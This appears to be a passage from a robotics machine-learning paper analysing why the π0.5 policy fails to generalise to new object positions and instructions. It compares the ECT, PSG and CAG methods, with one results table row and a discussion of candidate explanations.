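| π0.5, fully fine-tuned with ECT | 95.3 | 49.8 | 36.1 |

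The best-supported cause is that the original demonstrations let a policy succeed from memory. In the physical experiment, changing only how a fixed number of demonstrations were spread over layouts greatly raised success at unseen positions. More practice on the original tasks didn't have this effect when Chen and colleagues gave π0.5 a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded success on those tasks. Its success during training rose from about 80% to 88%, but every Position and Task score stayed within 4 points of its earlier value.

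What a policy learns also depends on what the added data varies. ECT varies where objects are but keeps the instruction fixed. With the language model frozen, it produces the highest Position score in the table, but the Task score stays about the same as the released π0.5's. This is consistent with the Spatial scenes, where the policy trained with ECT still picked up the bowl when told to move something else.

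PSG supports a second cause, at least for π0.5. The policy can already find the object, but the direct effect of the instruction overrides that ability. This is compatible with the first cause, since demonstrations that always show the object in its usual place would not train the policy to resolve the conflict. But the frozen π0.5 without ECT scores almost as well on Position as the released model does with PSG, so how the model is fine-tuned seems to matter too, though the two models' training also differed in other ways.

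CAG, which amplifies the instruction, improves the choice of object when the instruction names a new one, but slightly lowers average success after relocation. If the instruction were simply too weak, amplifying it should help in both cases, so there is much less support for that explanation.
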